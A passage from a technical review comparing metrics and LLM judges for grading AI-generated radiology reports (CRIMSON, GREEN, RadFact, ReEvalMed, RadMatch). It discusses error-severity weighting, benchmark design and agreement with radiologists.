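A normal template mentions no abnormalities, so it earns no credit, contains no false findings, and scores 0 for every patient who has an abnormality with nonzero weight. A negative score means the draft's false findings outweigh everything it got right, so a hospital would have done better to use the template. F1 and GREEN have no such reference point. With twenty shared normal statements, GREEN gave Report C 0.91, while CRIMSON would still give it 0.

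Because CRIMSON divides by the total weight, the penalty for an error depends on what else is wrong with the patient. The invented cervical rib lowers Report A's score by 0.25 / 1.5 = 0.17. In a patient whose only abnormality was a moderate effusion, the same error would lower the score by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50. A missed emergency also lowers the score less in a very sick patient. A draft that missed one of four urgent findings in an intensive care patient would still score 0.75.

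### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

Suppose Report A placed the tension pneumothorax on the left. CRIMSON would treat this as a real finding with a serious attribute error and cut the finding's credit from 1 to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The report would then score (0.67 + 0.5 - 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.61, still well above Report B.

CRIMSON's developers give partial credit because they think metrics should reflect how well a draft works when a radiologist checks it. A radiologist who reads "left tension pneumothorax" will look for one, find it on the right and correct the side. If the draft doesn't mention a pneumothorax, the radiologist has to notice it unprompted. On this view, Report A deserves its higher score even though it names the wrong side.

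The case is weaker if nobody checks the draft. A doctor could put a needle into the left side of the chest and injure the lung the patient is still breathing with. This patient also has fluid on the left, which makes the wrong side look more plausible. But the doctor would at least know to look for a tension pneumothorax, which Report B doesn't mention, and might recognise the mistake by listening to the chest. It isn't obvious which draft would do more harm, but a loss of 0.22 seems too small for an error that could lead to an invasive procedure on the wrong side.

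Report A would score much lower if CRIMSON followed RadFact in counting a wrong side as both an unsupported finding and an omission. It would lose all credit for the right-sided pneumothorax and receive the full penalty for an invented left-sided one. Its score would then be (0.5 - 0.25 - 1.0) / 1.5 = -0.50, below both Report B and the template. The choice between these rules depends on whether a radiologist will review the draft before anyone acts on it. Some physicians in the French survey treated preliminary reports as final, so developers can't assume that review always comes first.

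### The cost of ignoring normal findings

CRIMSON leaves normal findings out of its score because they can hide serious errors. Most chest X-ray reports contain several, and radiologists differ in how many they write down. Unlike GREEN, CRIMSON doesn't let a draft raise its score by listing or repeating them.

But some normal findings are the reason for the scan. Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray to check for a pneumothorax after a lung biopsy, which can puncture the lung. The radiologist writes "no pneumothorax" and mentions a small, harmless scar. A draft that mentions only the scar leaves the doctor's question unanswered, yet it gets a perfect CRIMSON score because it includes every abnormal finding. CRIMSON would penalize the opposite mistake, an invented pneumothorax, as a false urgent finding.

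Corbière and colleagues criticise CRIMSON for this gap. Their own metric, RadMatch, penalises a draft for leaving out a negative finding that answers the clinical question, but not for leaving out a routine one. CRIMSON already receives the indication, so its developers could add a similar rule without going back to counting every normal statement. They would then need to reconsider the zero point, because a normal template often contains the negative finding that answers the question.

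### Tests against radiologists

CRIMSON's developers tested it in three ways. On ReXVal, they compared its scores with the number of clinically significant errors the six radiologists counted. Kendall's tau was 0.61–0.71, and the Pearson correlation was 0.71–0.84.

They also built RadJudge, a set of 30 difficult cases in which a metric has to rank candidate reports the way experts would. In some cases the reference report is itself incomplete, for example because it omits the location of a finding or harmless signs of age. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, and no other metric passed more than 10. But the developers designed the cases around the same principles as the metric, so the result can show that CRIMSON follows its own rules but not that the rules are right. A metric that isn't given the patient's age, for instance, can't account for a worn spine being expected at 75. If most cases are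 a choice between two reports, choosing at random would pass about half, so scores of 10 or fewer suggest that the cases target the other metrics' known weaknesses.

RadPref is a better test of the rules because its ratings reflect how much each error matters to the radiologist, which an error count does not. It has 100 cases, each with a radiologist's report and two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON's scores agreed with these ratings more closely than those of any other metric its developers tested, and nearly as closely as the radiologists agreed with each other. Corbière and colleagues later ran CRIMSON on RadPref and got a tau of 0.64 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82.

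A model wrote some of RadPref's candidate reports from the X-ray, while others are reports on random patients, close matches by text similarity, or edited versions of the original. A random patient's report is easy to recognize as worse than one with a single edit, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation. A hospital choosing between two good models would face harder comparisons. The raters also shared a specialty with the doctors who helped write the severity guideline, so the test doesn't show whether emergency physicians or family doctors would set the levels differently.

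RadPref also includes the radiologists' severity level for each error. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist had found the same error, they gave it the same level 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, but moving a missed finding just one level, from urgent to actionable, halves its weight in the score. A version of Google's open model MedGemma, fine-tuned on GPT-5's answers for 140,000 pairs of reports, agreed with the radiologists nearly as often (74% to 80%). Like GREEN's model, it can run on a hospital's own computers.

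### How much the weights add

Comparing a weighted count of errors with an unweighted one can show whether the weights help. The table shows results from ReXVal. The first three rows give agreement with all the errors radiologists counted, and the last three give agreement with only the clinically significant ones.

| Method | Weighted by severity? | Radiologists' count | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
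| FineRadScore, GPT-4 | yes | all errors | 0.70 |
| FineRadScore, Claude 3 Opus | yes | all errors | 0.74 |
| Errors counted by GREEN's judge | no | all errors | 0.79 |
| Errors counted by CRIMSON's judge | yes | significant errors | 0.77–0.80 |
| Errors counted by CRIMSON's judge | no | significant errors | 0.72–0.74 |
| Errors counted by GREEN's judge | no | significant errors | 0.71–0.80 |

FineRadScore does worse than a plain error count, but the comparison is unfair because the target counts a missed emergency and a trivial slip as one error each. Any metric that scores them differently will match the target less closely. In *CREPE*, Cho, Jang and colleagues trained a small model to predict the number of errors in each of ReXVal's six categories, and it reached a tau of 0.786 without weighting the errors.

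The CRIMSON rows are more informative because the same judge produced both counts. Weighting raised tau by a few hundredths, which suggests that the weights help, but GREEN's unweighted count did as well in some comparisons. Each figure in the last three rows comes from only 50 cases. Huang and colleagues list a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.83 for GREEN's count on all 200 reports, and that interval would be about twice as wide with a quarter of the cases. The gap between CRIMSON's two counts is smaller than that uncertainty, although comparing them on the same cases is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

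ReXVal also can't test the distinction that sets CRIMSON apart from GREEN. It counts a missed tension pneumothorax and a missed moderate effusion as one significant error each, so giving the first twice the weight of the second could improve agreement with that count only by accident. The gain probably comes from minor errors, which CRIMSON weights at 0.25 or 0 instead of 1. GREEN is designed to do much the same thing with only two levels.

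Weighting critical errors more heavily than those that only need follow-up could improve a metric's agreement with RadPref's overall ratings. But when Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with CRIMSON, RadMatch did about as well on these ratings, even though its main score counts all significant errors equally. RadMatch also extracts and matches findings differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Still, it suggests that most of the agreement comes from finding the errors and discarding the trivial ones, and that the exact weights of the rest matter less. Very urgent findings are also rare, so a metric could handle them badly and still do well on average.

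Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found another problem with most ReXVal results. Researchers usually pool reports on different patients, and longer reports tend to contain more errors. Report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the radiologists' error counts, so a metric with a tau of 0.65 may be only a little more informative than a word count. To avoid this problem, Schwartz and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray, and checked how often each metric gave a better score to the one with fewer false findings and omissions.

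| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. CRIMSON beats GREEN on false findings and ties with it on omissions. The test has six pairs of candidate reports for each of 50 X-rays, so CRIMSON's overall lead of three points amounts to nine pairs at most. The test is also independent, since Schwartz and colleagues developed a competing metric. But the test again uses error counts as the target, so it can't show whether CRIMSON is better at ranking a dangerous report below a harmless one.

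### Who sets the weights

The earlier objection to weighting was that someone has to decide how many invented cervical ribs equal one missed pneumothorax. CRIMSON sets that number at four. If Report A contained three more invented findings of the same level, it would score (1.5 - 1.0) / 1.5 = 0.33 and tie with Report B. Many doctors would still prefer Report A, since deleting four harmless lines takes seconds. Others might stop trusting a draft with that many errors.

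Radiologists helped define CRIMSON's levels, but the weights given to those levels are also a judgement, and other researchers have chosen different weights. Schwartz and colleagues weight findings by their relevance to the indication, on a scale from 1 down to 0.1, and then square the result, so the least relevant findings count for a hundredth as much as the most relevant. In CRIMSON, the smallest nonzero weight is a quarter of the largest, and neither ratio comes from data on patient outcomes.

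In some comparisons, the exact weights don't matter. Report A scores better than Report B under CRIMSON's formula as long as an invented cervical rib weighs less than a missed tension pneumothorax, which few doctors would dispute, whatever the weight of the effusion. The exact weights matter when one draft has many small errors and the other has one large one, or when two errors of moderate severity are being compared. A developer who reports that one model beats another could also state how much the weights can change before the ranking changes.

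Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, propose that each hospital or department should set its own weights. They work at Harrison.ai, a company that develops radiology AI, and their framework, C6, is still in development. It would score a report on six qualities:

- *coverage*: whether the report includes the findings it should
- *correctness*: whether the findings it includes are true
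- *comprehensiveness*: whether it describes them in enough detail to act on
- *care*: how far its errors endanger the patient
- *coherence*: whether it is clear and consistent
- *conformity*: whether it follows the institution's style

The overall score is a weighted sum of the six scores. An emergency department would put most weight on care and coverage, because its priority is to catch acute problems. A cancer clinic that follows tumours over time would put more weight on correctness and comprehensiveness, because a few millimetres of growth can change the treatment. FineRadScore had explicit severity weighting in 2024, and CRIMSON had it a few months before Mall and colleagues wrote that existing metrics lack it.

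Weighting errors differently by setting makes clinical sense, since the same wrong measurement can be trivial in one department and decisive in another. But it also makes published scores harder to compare and lets a company choose the setting in which its model looks best. Publishing the level of every error along with the total score could avoid much of this. An emergency department and a cancer clinic could then apply their own weights to the same list of errors, and anyone who doubted a company's score could recalculate it.

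## ReEvalMed: testing whether a metric can tell serious errors from harmless ones

ReXVal can't show whether a metric separates serious errors from harmless ones, because its six radiologists often disagreed about which errors were serious. ReEvalMed, a benchmark from 2025, tests this by pairing each radiologist's report with a copy that contains a known change, either serious or harmless. Most metrics gave higher scores to the copies with serious changes than to those with harmless ones, although the design of the test exaggerates this failure. Large language models acting as judges catch almost every serious change, but many of them also penalize harmless ones.

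### Two ways to fail

A metric shows *discrimination* if it gives a low score to a report with a serious error, and *robustness* if it gives a high score to a report that differs from the reference only in harmless ways. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a metric could get perfect discrimination by giving 0 to every changed report, or perfect robustness by giving every report full marks.

The same test applies to Reports A and B. A good metric should score A high, because its errors are harmless, and B low. CRIMSON did this, but F1 scored B higher than A.

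Li and colleagues worked with clinicians and used professional guidelines, such as the Fleischner Society's, to write criteria covering 12 aspects of a report: location, severity, description (such as a tumour's shape and edges), negation, type of scan, size or distance, comparison with earlier scans, internal contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, typing and grammar errors, and style. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote chest X-ray reports to make pairs that differed in one aspect. Location, severity, description and comparison had 60 pairs each, split evenly between omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies. The other eight aspects had 20 each. Of the 400 pairs, half contained serious errors and half contained harmless ones. Clinicians reviewed all of them.

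Reporting an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm is a typical serious error, because it can lead to a different treatment. Calling a "3-cm mass" a "3-cm lesion" changes nothing. Other examples, in paraphrase:

| Aspect | Serious change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | a 3 cm mass becomes 8 cm | a breathing tube 1 cm from the fork of the windpipe becomes 0.9 cm |
| Comparison | fluid in the lungs has worsened, not improved | an effusion with no change becomes "essentially unchanged" |
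| Uncertainty | a shadow that may or may not be pneumonia becomes pneumonia | a possible infiltrate becomes a likely one |

Some of the labels are debatable. A doctor might well prescribe antibiotics for a likely infiltrate but not for a possible one.

### How existing metrics scored

The table shows each metric's average score out of 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words two reports share, and RaTEScore compares their medical terms.

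| Metric | Compares | Serious changes (lower is better) | Harmless changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | words | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | words | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | word meanings | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | clinical terms and relations | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | clinical terms | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 14 labels | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | findings, with an LLM judge | 74.3 | 74.8 |

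Only CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless changes higher than the serious errors, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. GREEN's result is more surprising because its formula is supposed to ignore insignificant errors.

CheXbert did well where its labels record the difference. They distinguish present, absent and uncertain findings, and it averaged 60.3 on serious changes of certainty against 89.7 on harmless ones. They don't record size, and there it averaged 94.4 and 95.0. (Each of these averages covers only ten pairs.)

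The test puts metrics that compare words at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the serious pairs, but often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed phrase. A 40-word report that changes "left" to "right" still shares 39 of its 40 words with the original, whereas "a 3-cm mass" and "a 3-cm lesion" share only two words of three. They made these cuts so that matching text elsewhere in the report would not inflate the robustness scores. But real drafts are full reports, in which a harmless rewording would lower the score much less. The high scores for serious errors are a more realistic warning, because a real draft can also surround one dangerous mistake with correct text.

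The same problem affects a smaller test, in which Li and colleagues rewrote four reports at five levels of severity. On every metric, the reports with one serious error scored higher than those with minor factual errors, when they should have scored lower. The minor errors often involved more rewriting.

An earlier study, *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), tested robustness on whole reports, using 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style, then added errors to make a draft. Each metric scored the draft against both the original and the restyled report. The two scores should have been the same because the errors were the same. Six of the seven metrics, including BERTScore and RadGraph F1, gave better scores at every hospital when the styles matched. The exception was a version of FineRadScore in which GPT-4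 counts the lines that need correcting.

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in radiologists' CT reports and measured how far each metric's score fell. GREEN's score fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with several, while BERTScore's fell by only 0.02 with several. GREEN also agreed best with experts on 175 cases chosen because the metrics disagreed about them. However, a language model inserted the errors, and nobody independently checked them.

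### Verdicts instead of scores

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single number can't separate serious errors from harmless ones, because a low score could come from one dangerous error or several trivial ones. Instead, they had language models list the differences between two reports and label each one critical (a contradiction within the report), significant or insignificant. A report fails if it has at least one critical or significant error. Discrimination is the percentage of serious changes the model flags, and robustness is the percentage of harmless changes it passes, so higher is better for both.

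Lu and colleagues compared existing metrics on the same 400 pairs. They gave each metric a cut-off score, below which a report fails, and chose the cut-off that made the lower of the two percentages as high as possible.

| Metric | Serious changes flagged | Harmless changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
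| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |

BLEU did far worse than a coin toss, which would get half of each kind of pair right. Reversing its verdicts, so that a report fails when it closely matches the reference, would get about 81% of each kind right and beat CRIMSON, even though that is not a sensible way to grade reports. The result reflects how ReEvalMed trimmed its harmless pairs, and is weak evidence of how BLEU would do on real drafts.

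Lu and colleagues tried two ways of prompting the judges. In *one pass*, the model finds and labels the differences in a single answer. In *two passes*, it first lists the differences and then labels each in a separate call, using criteria for that aspect of the report. They hoped separating the steps would stop mistakes in one from affecting the other.

| Judge | One pass: flagged / passed | Two passes: flagged / passed |
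|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% / 42.5% | 95.0% / 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% / 84.0% | 98.0% / 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% / 57.5% | 65.0% / 79.5% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% / 64.0% | 97.5% / 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% / 8.0% | 95.5% / 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.0% / 39.5% | 78.5% / 70.5% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% / 9.0% | 67.0% / 67.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, trained | 75.5% / 80.0% | 66.5% / 90.5% |

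Most untrained judges flagged nearly all the serious changes but also many of the harmless ones. These false alarms matter in practice because most differences between reports are minor. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and the other 90 differ only in harmless ways. At its one-pass rates, GPT-5.1 would flag about 62 drafts, 52 of them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 24, 14 of them wrongly, and miss one serious error. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better at catching serious errors without flagging harmless differences.

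The second pass helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude and LingShu much worse, so a hospital would have to test its chosen model with one pass and with two. Two passes also cost about twice as much.

To train the two small models, Lu and colleagues made 4,000 new pairs from 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each report one serious and one harmless change. A clinician reviewed 400 of the pairs and rejected 28. In one rejected pair, the change labeled serious only said the image was too blurred to read, which would lead to a repeat X-ray. In another, the two reports were identical. Lu and colleagues first trained the models to produce the labels, then used DPO to train them to prefer the correct severity label over its opposite.

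Training greatly improved both models, but the best trained version, MedGemma with two passes, averages 78.5% across the two measures, below untrained LingShu with one pass (81.8%) and Claude (87.8%). Lu and colleagues write that their trained judges surpass medical models of LingShu's size, which is true of the balance between the two measures but not of the average. The trained models may also have had an advantage, because Claude analyzed ReEvalMed's examples before describing the kinds of error to plant, although its instructions forbade reusing them.

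CRIMSON averages 77.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best trained judge's score, although its cut-off came from the test pairs, which helped it. A single score can therefore separate serious from harmless errors fairly well if the metric grades each error before adding up the grades. The labelled list still has the advantage of showing a radiologist why a report failed.

On 50 pairs from Open-i, a collection with shorter and simpler reports, the differences nearly vanished. RadFact, FineRadScore, Claude and the trained MedGemma all got every pair right.

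### Judges for other kinds of scan

ReEvalMed covers only chest X-rays. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on two other sets. One was the findings part of the RadEval test set, with AI drafts of chest X-ray reports. The other was RaTE-Eval, which has 444 test pairs, each with an expert score from 0 to 5, covering nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body. The paper's own metric, VERT, uses GREEN's prompt but also has the judge give an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1, instead of calculating one from the counts.

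With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the metrics had these values of Kendall's tau, ignoring the sign:

| Metric | RadEval (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (expert scores) |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.371 | 0.447 |
| GREEN | 0.332 | 0.420 |
| RadFact | 0.295 | 0.312 |
| CRIMSON | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| FineRadScore | 0.173 | 0.137 |
| Errors counted with GREEN's prompt | 0.561 | 0.197 |

Counting errors worked best when the radiologists had also counted errors, and worked poorly when they had rated overall quality. How good a metric looks therefore depends heavily on what the radiologists were asked to do.

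CRIMSON and FineRadScore did well on ReEvalMed but poorly here. CRIMSON's rules are for chest X-rays, which could explain its result on RaTE-Eval but not on RadEval. Another likely reason is that each ReEvalMed pair isolates one change, while a real draft can contain many errors that the judge must find, match and add up. The judge models also differed between the two studies.

Bologna and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the judges:

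- **Prompting.** Giving the judge a scoring formula usually lowered agreement, and a written rubric had mixed effects. Rewording VERT's prompt hardly mattered.
- **More reasoning.** This often hurt. With GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus's tau fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort.
- **Examples.** On RadEval, error descriptions and ten examples with radiologists' annotations raised VERT's tau from 0.359 to 0.445. On RaTE-Eval the same prompt barely helped, while ten random examples from RadEval raised tau from 0.445 to 0.490.
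- **Fine-tuning.** Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned on reports from RaTE-Eval's training set, reached 0.578 on its test set, the best result of all. It was also fast, scoring the whole set in 36 seconds, against about 22 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. But on RadEval its tau was only 0.185, so it had probably learned how RaTE-Eval's experts give scores more than how to judge reports in general.

Agreement also varied by type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERT's tau was 0.56 for CT, 0.53 for X-rays, 0.46 for MRI and 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels. Each group has only 36 to 84 pairs.

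When Bologna and colleagues planted up to three errors of one kind in a report, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions whenever there was more than one. They might therefore penalize a draft too lightly for missing both the tension pneumothorax and the effusion.

### Planted errors, fixed criteria and no image

Planted errors make a controlled test possible, but the person or model planting an error may misjudge its importance. Corbière and colleagues meant every error they planted in CT reports to be significant, but of the errors that radiologists found, they rated only 29% as significant. Planted errors also may not resemble the errors that report-writing models make. In the CT test by Sharma and colleagues, most of the planted errors were swapped sides or reversed negations.

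Criteria written in advance can also miss errors that nobody anticipated. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found this with written answers to medical questions, which graders score against a checklist. They planted one error in each answer and scored it again. On all three benchmarks, the score most often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original. Adding a criterion for a known type of error helped, but it also led the grader to flag real studies as fabricated.

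A fixed label can't account for the patient either. ReEvalMed's clinicians decided whether a change was serious by comparing two texts, and the judges that Lu and colleagues tested also receive only the two reports. Like GREEN's judge, they can't consider the reason for the scan unless a report states it.

None of these judges uses the image. As Schwartz and colleagues point out, if the radiologist and the draft miss the same finding, comparing the two reports can't reveal it. Their metric, RadRef, needs no reference report. It uses a model to estimate the probability of each of 69 findings from the X-ray, then checks the draft against those estimates. If the estimated probability of a pneumothorax is 0.9, a draft that states it earns 0.15 points, one that doesn't mention it earns 0, and one that denies it loses 0.65 (before weighting by relevance and confidence). Report C would therefore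 lose points for denying the pneumothorax, while Report B would only miss the points for stating it.

Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists annotate two reports for each of 100 X-rays, one written by an AI model and the other by a radiologist. The tau between RadRef and their omission counts was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. That is respectable for a metric with no reference report, but RadRef depends on how well its underlying model reads X-rays. If that model and the draft report both miss a pneumothorax, RadRef will miss it too.

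## MetricEval-BodyCT and RadMatch: grading CT reports error by error

*MetricEval-BodyCT* is a set of 300 CT reports in which radiologists marked each error and judged whether it was clinically significant. Corbière and colleagues built it in 2026 to test RadMatch, their metric that lists the errors in a report and gives each a level of urgency. The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report contained but much less on how many were significant, which limits how well any measure of severity can perform. Corbière and colleagues also used RadMatch to test 23 report-writing models. Reports from most of the CT models contained a greater number of significant errors than a fixed template describing a normal scan.

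### 300 edited reports

The dataset starts from 100 radiologists' reports from several American centres, half on chest CT scans and half on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times, planting errors according to a plan. Of the 300 versions, 16 had no planned errors, 84 had one or two, 100 had three or four, and 100 had five to seven. Corbière and colleagues kept length and style balanced across these levels so that text length would not predict the number of errors. As a result, word count barely correlates with the radiologists' total error counts (a tau of 0.02, compared with 0.59 on ReXVal).

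Four radiologists took part, and two of them read each version without knowing the plan. In 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors. Fabricated findings made up 57% of these, wrong certainty 14% and omissions 9%. The mix mostly reflects the plan, so it is weak evidence of which errors report-writing models make.

The versions were meant to contain an average of 3.6 errors, but the radiologists logged an average of only 2.6. They must have overlooked some of the changes or not considered them errors. They rarely logged errors in the unaltered versions, with three in 32 readings.

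### Where radiologists draw the line

The planted errors were all meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. They rated 71% of the fabricated findings insignificant. Fabricated findings are often benign, like the worn spine in Report A. The share of fabrications rated insignificant fell from 83% in versions with one or two planted errors to 65% in those with five to seven. Perhaps the model ran out of benign findings to add, or perhaps radiologists judge an error more harshly when the report already has several.

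Agreement between two radiologists, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.69 for total errors and 0.40 for significant ones. The dataset's release page gives the same result as percentages. When two radiologists both saw a difference between two versions of a report, they agreed on which had more errors 90% of the time and on which had more significant errors 76% of the time.

A metric that perfectly reproduced one radiologist's judgments of which errors are significant would therefore have a tau of only 0.40 with the other radiologist. Low agreement also makes a good score hard to interpret. A metric that reaches 0.40 may be separating significant errors from minor ones, or it may just be counting all errors, since reports with more errors tend to have more significant ones.

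Radiologists also disagree about urgency in ordinary reports. In *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), a working group of the American College of Radiology defined three categories of findings, which call for communication and a decision within minutes, hours or days. In *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports* (2020), Visser, de Vries and Kors had two radiologists sort 1,000 reports from a Dutch hospital into these categories and a fourth for reports with nothing actionable. The radiologists disagreed on 188 reports, usually by one level. They agreed less on the most urgent category, in which one put 13 reports and the other 25, with 12 in common.

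Whether a finding needed special communication also depended on why the doctor had ordered the scan. After the two radiologists resolved their disagreements, 325 reports had an actionable finding. One radiologist then reconsidered these reports with the clinical context in mind and decided that 230 needed no special communication. For example, if a doctor suspects pneumonia and the scan shows it, nobody needs to phone the doctor. An error about that pneumonia would still matter, so categories designed for deciding when to call a doctor don't transfer perfectly to grading errors.

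### How RadMatch compares two reports

RadMatch works in three steps: extraction, matching and grading. Its usual judge is Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

First, the judge splits each report into findings and gives each one a level. RadMatch adapts the College's three categories and adds a level for findings that need no action.

| Level | What it calls for | Examples |
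|---|---|---|
| Critical | communication within minutes | tension pneumothorax, aortic dissection |
| Urgent | attention within hours or days | abscess, large pleural effusion |
| Notable | follow-up, tests or treatment | moderate pleural effusion, 7 mm lung nodule |
| Routine | nothing | worn spine, calcified aorta |

The severity of omitting a pertinent negative depends on the reason for the scan, so leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a significant error only if the doctor suspected one. Adding a normal statement that the radiologist didn't write carries no penalty.

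The second step pairs findings that describe the same thing, even if the two reports contradict each other about it. "No pneumothorax" pairs with "moderate pneumothorax", and a left-sided pneumothorax pairs with a right-sided one if there is no better match. In RadFact, a single mistake of this kind counts as both an omission and a fabrication, and pairing the findings prevents this. One finding can also pair with several, so "bilateral pleural effusions" pairs with both a left and a right effusion that the other report lists separately.

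The third step grades each pair. Fixed rules compare whether the finding is present, which side it is on and how it has changed. The judge handles less clear-cut attributes, such as appearance, diagnosis and certainty. Only major differences, those that would change what doctors do, count as errors. RadMatch ranks certainty as definite, probable, possible or absent. A difference of one level is minor and a difference of two is major, so turning "possible rib fracture" into "rib fracture" counts as an error, which RadFact can miss.

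RadMatch then counts the contradicted, misdescribed, omitted and fabricated findings. It gives one total for all errors and another for significant errors, which are those graded above routine. It also keeps the full list of errors, so a radiologist who disagrees with a score can find and overrule the entry that led to it.

Counting errors in matched findings also removes the reward for repetition that made GREEN a poor training target. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the full text of each ReXVal candidate report, its GREEN score rose by 0.08 on average, but RadMatch's error count hardly changed. Adding three hedged abnormal statements raised that count by 2.3.

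### Scoring the three drafts with RadMatch

If Report A's three inventions are all routine, the counts are:

| Errors counted | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Significant errors | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Critical and urgent errors only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(RadMatch's instructions treat harmless anatomical variants as normal, so it might not count the cervical rib at all, leaving A with two errors in the first row.)

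B ranks first by the total and A ranks first by the significant count, so the ranking depends on where the judge draws the line between routine and notable findings, a distinction radiologists disagree about. If the patient had come in with a numb hand, the judge might class the cervical rib as notable, and A would tie with B. If it also classed the tortuous aorta as notable, A would do worse than B.

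Above that line, the main count ignores the levels. Missing the moderate effusion would count against B as much as missing the tension pneumothorax, whereas CRIMSON would penalise it half as much. Placing A's pneumothorax on the wrong side would also count as one significant error, like B's omission. The last row of the table, which counts only critical and urgent errors, does separate the pneumothorax from the effusion, but that count agrees less well with radiologists. On MetricEval-BodyCT, its tau with their significant errors is 0.30, against 0.45 for the main count. Many errors that radiologists call significant are not urgent, and a count that leaves them out will match less well, so this doesn't show that RadMatch assigns the upper levels badly.

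### One prompt does about as well

Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with existing metrics on four sets of reports. As a much simpler alternative, they also gave the same judge the two reports and asked for the number of clinically significant errors. The table shows each method's Kendall's tau with the radiologists' counts.

| Test set | Errors radiologists counted | RadMatch | Single prompt | Best other metric | Between radiologists |
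|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | all | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RadEval | significant | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 | – |
| RadPref | significant | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | significant | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | all | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

RadMatch beats the published metrics on every test set, but the comparison uses those metrics' overall scores. As earlier sections showed, counting the errors found with GREEN's prompt does about as well as RadMatch on ReXVal and on the findings sections of RadEval. Much of RadMatch's advantage on these sets seems to come from reporting an error count, which is also what the radiologists reported.

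Some of RadMatch's lead on RadEval also comes from telling apart patients whose drafts have more or fewer errors overall. When Corbière and colleagues compared only drafts for the same scan, its lead over CRIMSON on significant errors shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

On the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement between RadMatch and the radiologists is slightly higher than agreement among the radiologists. This doesn't make RadMatch a better judge, because if each radiologist applies a shared standard with some personal inconsistency, a metric that applies it consistently will match each of them better than they match one another. RadMatch reaches the radiologists' level only on this question, which is the one they agree about least. On the main target listed on the release page, the radiologists' ranking of the three versions of each report by accuracy, RadMatch scores 0.51, compared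 with 0.46 for CRIMSON and 0.65 between radiologists.

The single prompt does about as well as all three steps of RadMatch, and clearly better on total errors in CT reports. But although it was asked to count only significant errors, its count is closer to the total number of errors. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists found 0.77 significant errors per report and 2.64 errors of any kind. The single prompt returned 2.40, while RadMatch returned 1.15. The single prompt also tracked insignificant errors slightly better than significant ones (0.46 against 0.42), whereas RadMatch tracked insignificant errors less well (0.17 against 0.45).

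A method can therefore reach a tau of 0.42 with significant errors, which looks as good as a radiologist's, while barely separating those errors from trivial ones. Anyone testing a severity measure should also check how strongly it correlates with trivial errors, which it is not meant to measure.

Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models as judges. GPT-6 Astra, the newest proprietary model, brought no clear gain over the best open models, and only the smallest model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, did much worse. But scores from different judges aren't comparable, even if the judges rank reports equally well. On ReXVal, Gemma found 1.46 errors per report and GPT-4.1 found 1.62, with the same tau.

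### Radiologists check 1,091 decisions

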